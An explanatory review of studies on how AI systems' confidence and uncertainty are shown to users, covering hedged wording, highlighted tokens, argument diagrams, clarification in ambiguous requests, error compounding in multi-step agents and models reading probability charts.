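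To find the errors, users need confidence scores that not only are well calibrated but also separate right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews how well confidence separates the two, using the area under the curve. Most values for realistic factual questions are between 0.70 and 0.85 (guessing would give 0.5). In the paper's example, withholding doubtful answers to cut the error rate from 25% to 5% also discards more than half of the right ones. Users would then see at most about 40 of every 100 answers.

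### What readers infer from the text

If the interface shows no estimate, users have to judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these judgements with the models' own confidence, which they took from word probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models are now old, but the comparison is still the clearest measurement of uncertainty that a system has and its user does not receive. The table shows the area under the curve:

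| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People who read the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People also greatly overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. This may be partly because the researchers selected questions across the whole range of model confidence. The models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, probably less often than participants expected from everyday use. The selection of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

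In the second experiment, 179 people read explanations of different lengths that began with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". People were more confident when the phrase expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them identify the wrong answers.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system whose wording matches its confidence by keeping only the responses in which the two agreed. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge. When participants chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

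### Hedges, alternatives and highlighted words

A hedge in the text needs no extra space on the screen, but its effect depends on the exact phrase. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different openings. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would be hard to predict, so a developer who wants a phrase to convey a particular probability has to test it on readers.

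In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) report a preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions with a language model's help. Expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance and made people's answers more accurate, particularly when the model hedged in the first person. People may read an impersonal hedge as a routine disclaimer, while "I'm not sure" plainly refers to the answer that follows.

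Displaying alternative answers side by side can show both that the output is uncertain and what else might be true. For the time of the patient's meal, the screen could show "8 a.m. (7 of 10 runs), 10 a.m. (3 of 10 runs)", and the nurse would know what to ask the patient. This works for short answers, but with two versions of a long summary, she would have to search for the differences unless the software marked them.

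Highlighting marks the doubtful parts of a longer text. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 30 programmers who had to correct short programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each programmer did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens the model had given the lowest probability, and one with highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit.

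| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (limit of 10 minutes) | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Automated tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens that programmers changed | – | 26% | 65% |

Highlighting improbable tokens in generated code gave no benefit over no highlighting. A new variable can have many good names, so each has a low probability without being wrong. In one task, the only mistake was an extra "0", but the highlights on improbable tokens fell on correct words such as "if" and "return". People were significantly faster with highlights on tokens likely to be edited than with highlights on improbable tokens, but the differences in tests passed were not significant.

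The better highlights were close to an answer key. Nine other programmers had already corrected the same programs, and the researchers highlighted whatever at least four out of six of them had changed. The experiment shows how useful accurate highlights could be, but a working tool would have to predict the edits for code that nobody has corrected yet.

### One score, a score for each step, or coloured words

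Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three levels of detail. Their 192 participants, 48 in each group, had no medical occupation. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. They could follow links in the answer or use a search panel before deciding.

One group saw no uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the answer with its less probable words shaded in red, and could adjust how many words the software shaded. Bold figures differ significantly from the group that saw no uncertainty:

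| Display | Agreed with the AI | Clicked a link | Searched the web | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67% | 56% | 34% | 4.25 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | No significant change | No significant change | **4.09** | 62% |
| Each argument | 67% | **32%** | **25%** | **3.96** | 65% |
| Each word | **73%** | No significant change | No significant change | 4.16 | 65% |

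None of the displays made people more accurate. The shaded words increased agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points both when it was right (from 83% to 89%) and when it was wrong (from 52% to 57%). Half the AI's answers were wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. People may have agreed more often because most words in an answer have a high probability, which leaves the text mostly unshaded and makes it look reliable.

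The argument diagram had a different drawback. People who saw it checked outside sources less, apparently because the diagram itself felt like a check. But its scores came from the same model as the answer, so it could not replace an independent source. They still checked selectively, searching the web more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

The groups differed in more than the level of detail. The shaded words used word probabilities, while the other two displays used stated confidence, and the diagram also contained arguments against the claim. Villavicencio and colleagues chose the usual method for each level of detail to keep the displays realistic, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of detail. They did not calibrate the scores. Several significant results only just reach the usual threshold, and the study tested many outcomes, so the results need replicating,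 particularly the increase in agreement.

The result for a single score looks less favourable than Kim and colleagues' result for hedges, although both studies used medical questions. Participants in the single-score study were already sceptical. Many said they checked answers because they had seen language models make mistakes, and a warning adds less for someone who already expects errors.

### Checking answers in ordinary conversations

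An experiment that puts a search panel beside every question encourages people to check answers. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied what users do without such encouragement, using two large collections of conversations with ChatGPT and other assistants up to 2025. They used a language model to classify the user's next message after each of 489,283 answers. About 369,000 of these messages replied to a checkable claim or recommendation. Users asked for support for the answer or disputed it in 28.7% of these cases and otherwise carried on.

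About 32% of the answers contained wording that invoked research, experts or another authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address that users could check. The software that detected such wording was right in about two thirds of a small sample, which lowers the ratio of answers with such wording to answers with a web address from 24 to 1 to about 16 to 1. The exported conversations may also lack some links that users saw. Still, a phrase such as "according to the official guideline" can make an answer look sourced even when it doesn't link to the guideline.

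The ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was 10% higher after a hedged answer than after a confident one. For example, if 15 users ask for every 70 who carry on after a confident answer, about 16 or 17 would ask after a hedged one. This is a correlation, and models probably hedge more on topics that people would question anyway. The records also omit link clicks and searches elsewhere, so they cannot be used to determine whether a hedge led to a successful check.

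### When the system misunderstands the request

A system can also be unsure what the user means. If the nurse writes "Move Mr Smith's scan to tomorrow" and the ward has two patients called Smith, the assistant may know everything about both and still move the wrong scan. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this problem in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, using recordings of a puzzle game. In the game, a person who could see the target pattern but not the AI system's board told the system which of 24 similar pieces to place.

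GPT-4.1 placed the right piece 53% of the time, but its word probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. When asked separately for the chance of each piece, it gave the piece it had placed an average of 55%, a far better calibrated estimate. Both kinds of estimate were similarly weak at distinguishing right placements from wrong ones, with areas under the curve of 0.64 for the word probabilities and 0.65 for the stated chances.

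Vaguer instructions increased both the model's stated uncertainty and its errors. Adding similar pieces to the board raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the stated uncertainty. The model often moved most of its confidence to one wrong piece instead of spreading it across the similar ones. The system did not detect this uncertainty, so no display of the model's confidence would have revealed it.

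The models also rarely asked for clarification. In the version with images, GPT-4.1 did so on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. Their replies usually repeated the person's vague description, so the person had no way to notice a mistake.

The researchers then asked 210 people to read recorded exchanges and decide whether to accept each placement. The system had placed the right piece in only 36% of these cases. The last column below is calculated from that rate. It counts a response as good if the person accepted a right placement or did not accept a wrong one.

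| What people saw | Accepted right placements | Accepted wrong placements | Good responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, with hedges on about half the wrong placements | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, with hedges chosen by the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

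Well-placed hedges worked almost as well as seeing the board, but the researchers needed to know the right answers to place them. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty were slightly worse than no hedges, because on these turns that uncertainty did not distinguish right placements from wrong ones at all, and people became more cautious about both.

The precise description needed no estimate of uncertainty and still prevented many mistakes. On the ward, the assistant could reply "I have moved the scan for John Smith, bed 4, to 9 a.m. tomorrow", and the nurse would see at once if it had moved the wrong patient's scan. The participants judged single messages and did not play the game, so the effect on a live conversation may differ.

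### Agents that carry out many steps

An agent uses a language model to plan and carry out actions, such as opening files, running software or sending messages. Suppose the nurse asks an agent to prepare a patient's discharge, which takes 20 steps. If each step has a 98% chance of being right given that all the earlier ones were, the whole task has only a 67% chance of being right (0.98²⁰). A screen showing "98%" beside every step would look reassuring even though about one discharge in three would contain a mistake. At 95% per step, the chance that the whole task is right falls to 36%. For that chance to be 90%, each step needs about 99.5%.

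If checks along the way let an agent repair half of its mistakes, the 67% rises to about 82%. But a check that starts from the same misunderstanding as the agent will not catch the resulting error. An agent that opened the wrong Mr Smith's record can book his transport with 99% confidence, and the booking may be otherwise correct. The nurse therefore needs to see how likely the result is to be what she asked for, and which assumptions the later steps depend on.

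An agent can also stop and ask the nurse. If a question takes the nurse one minute to answer and settles the matter, and undoing a wrong transport booking takes 20 minutes, the agent should ask when the chance of a mistake is above 5%. For a letter to the wrong family, which might take 200 minutes to put right, the threshold is 0.5%. This rule requires well-calibrated probabilities. An agent that states 98% confidence but is right 82% of the time would estimate the chance of a mistake at 2% and go ahead with the booking, although the real chance is 18%.

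Researchers have tested only parts of this with people. Villavicencio and colleagues describe an experiment by He and colleagues in which participants could see the separate steps of a language model's decision process. This encouraged critical thinking, but it also increased mental effort and did not improve the joint performance of people and AI. When the argument diagram included a score for each part of the reasoning, people checked less. None of the experiments described here tested whether confidence figures for an agent's actions help people step in at the right moment during a long task. Until someone tests this, showing a short list of assumptions and pausing before high-stakes actions seem safer than showing 20 percentages.

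### AI systems as readers of charts

Agents increasingly read charts that designers made for people. *How Do Artificial Agents Make Decisions in Light of Visual Data?* (Loza and Monadjemi, 2026) tested how accurately four models that accept images could estimate a chance of winning, between 5% and 100%, from five kinds of chart. The average error was 8 percentage points for GPT-4o, 12 for Qwen3-VL, 13 for Gemma-4 and 20 for Granite3.2-Vision. The models made almost no error with pie charts and were off by about 8 points with bar charts. They tended to underestimate the chance when it was shown with circles or triangles and to overestimate it with icon arrays, which help people judge risks.

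In a second experiment, GPT-4o was given a chart and chose whether to pay between $10 and $100 for a chance to win $100 by calling one of two software functions, as an agent would. About 80% of its choices matched the rule of betting only when the expected winnings exceed the cost. It declined 26% of good bets and accepted 16% of bad ones. The prompt did not include an instruction to maximise expected winnings, so some refusals could reflect caution instead of error.

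Misreading the charts probably explains less than half of the mismatches. An error of 8 points in a given direction changes the best choice in only about one in twelve of these bets, where the cost is within $8 of the expected winnings. The results for each chart also suggest a separate problem with how the models choose. GPT-4o made its most rational choices with circles, icon arrays and plain text. It did unexpectedly badly with pie and bar charts when the bet was very favourable, even though the models read those two charts best.

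The decision experiment used one older model and simple pictures of a single probability. Newer models may do better, and charts of a whole distribution may be harder to interpret. But plain text was among the best formats, and software can supply it without extra work. If the ward's risk scores go to an agent as well as to the nurse, the agent should receive "30%" as a number, and only the nurse needs the icon array.
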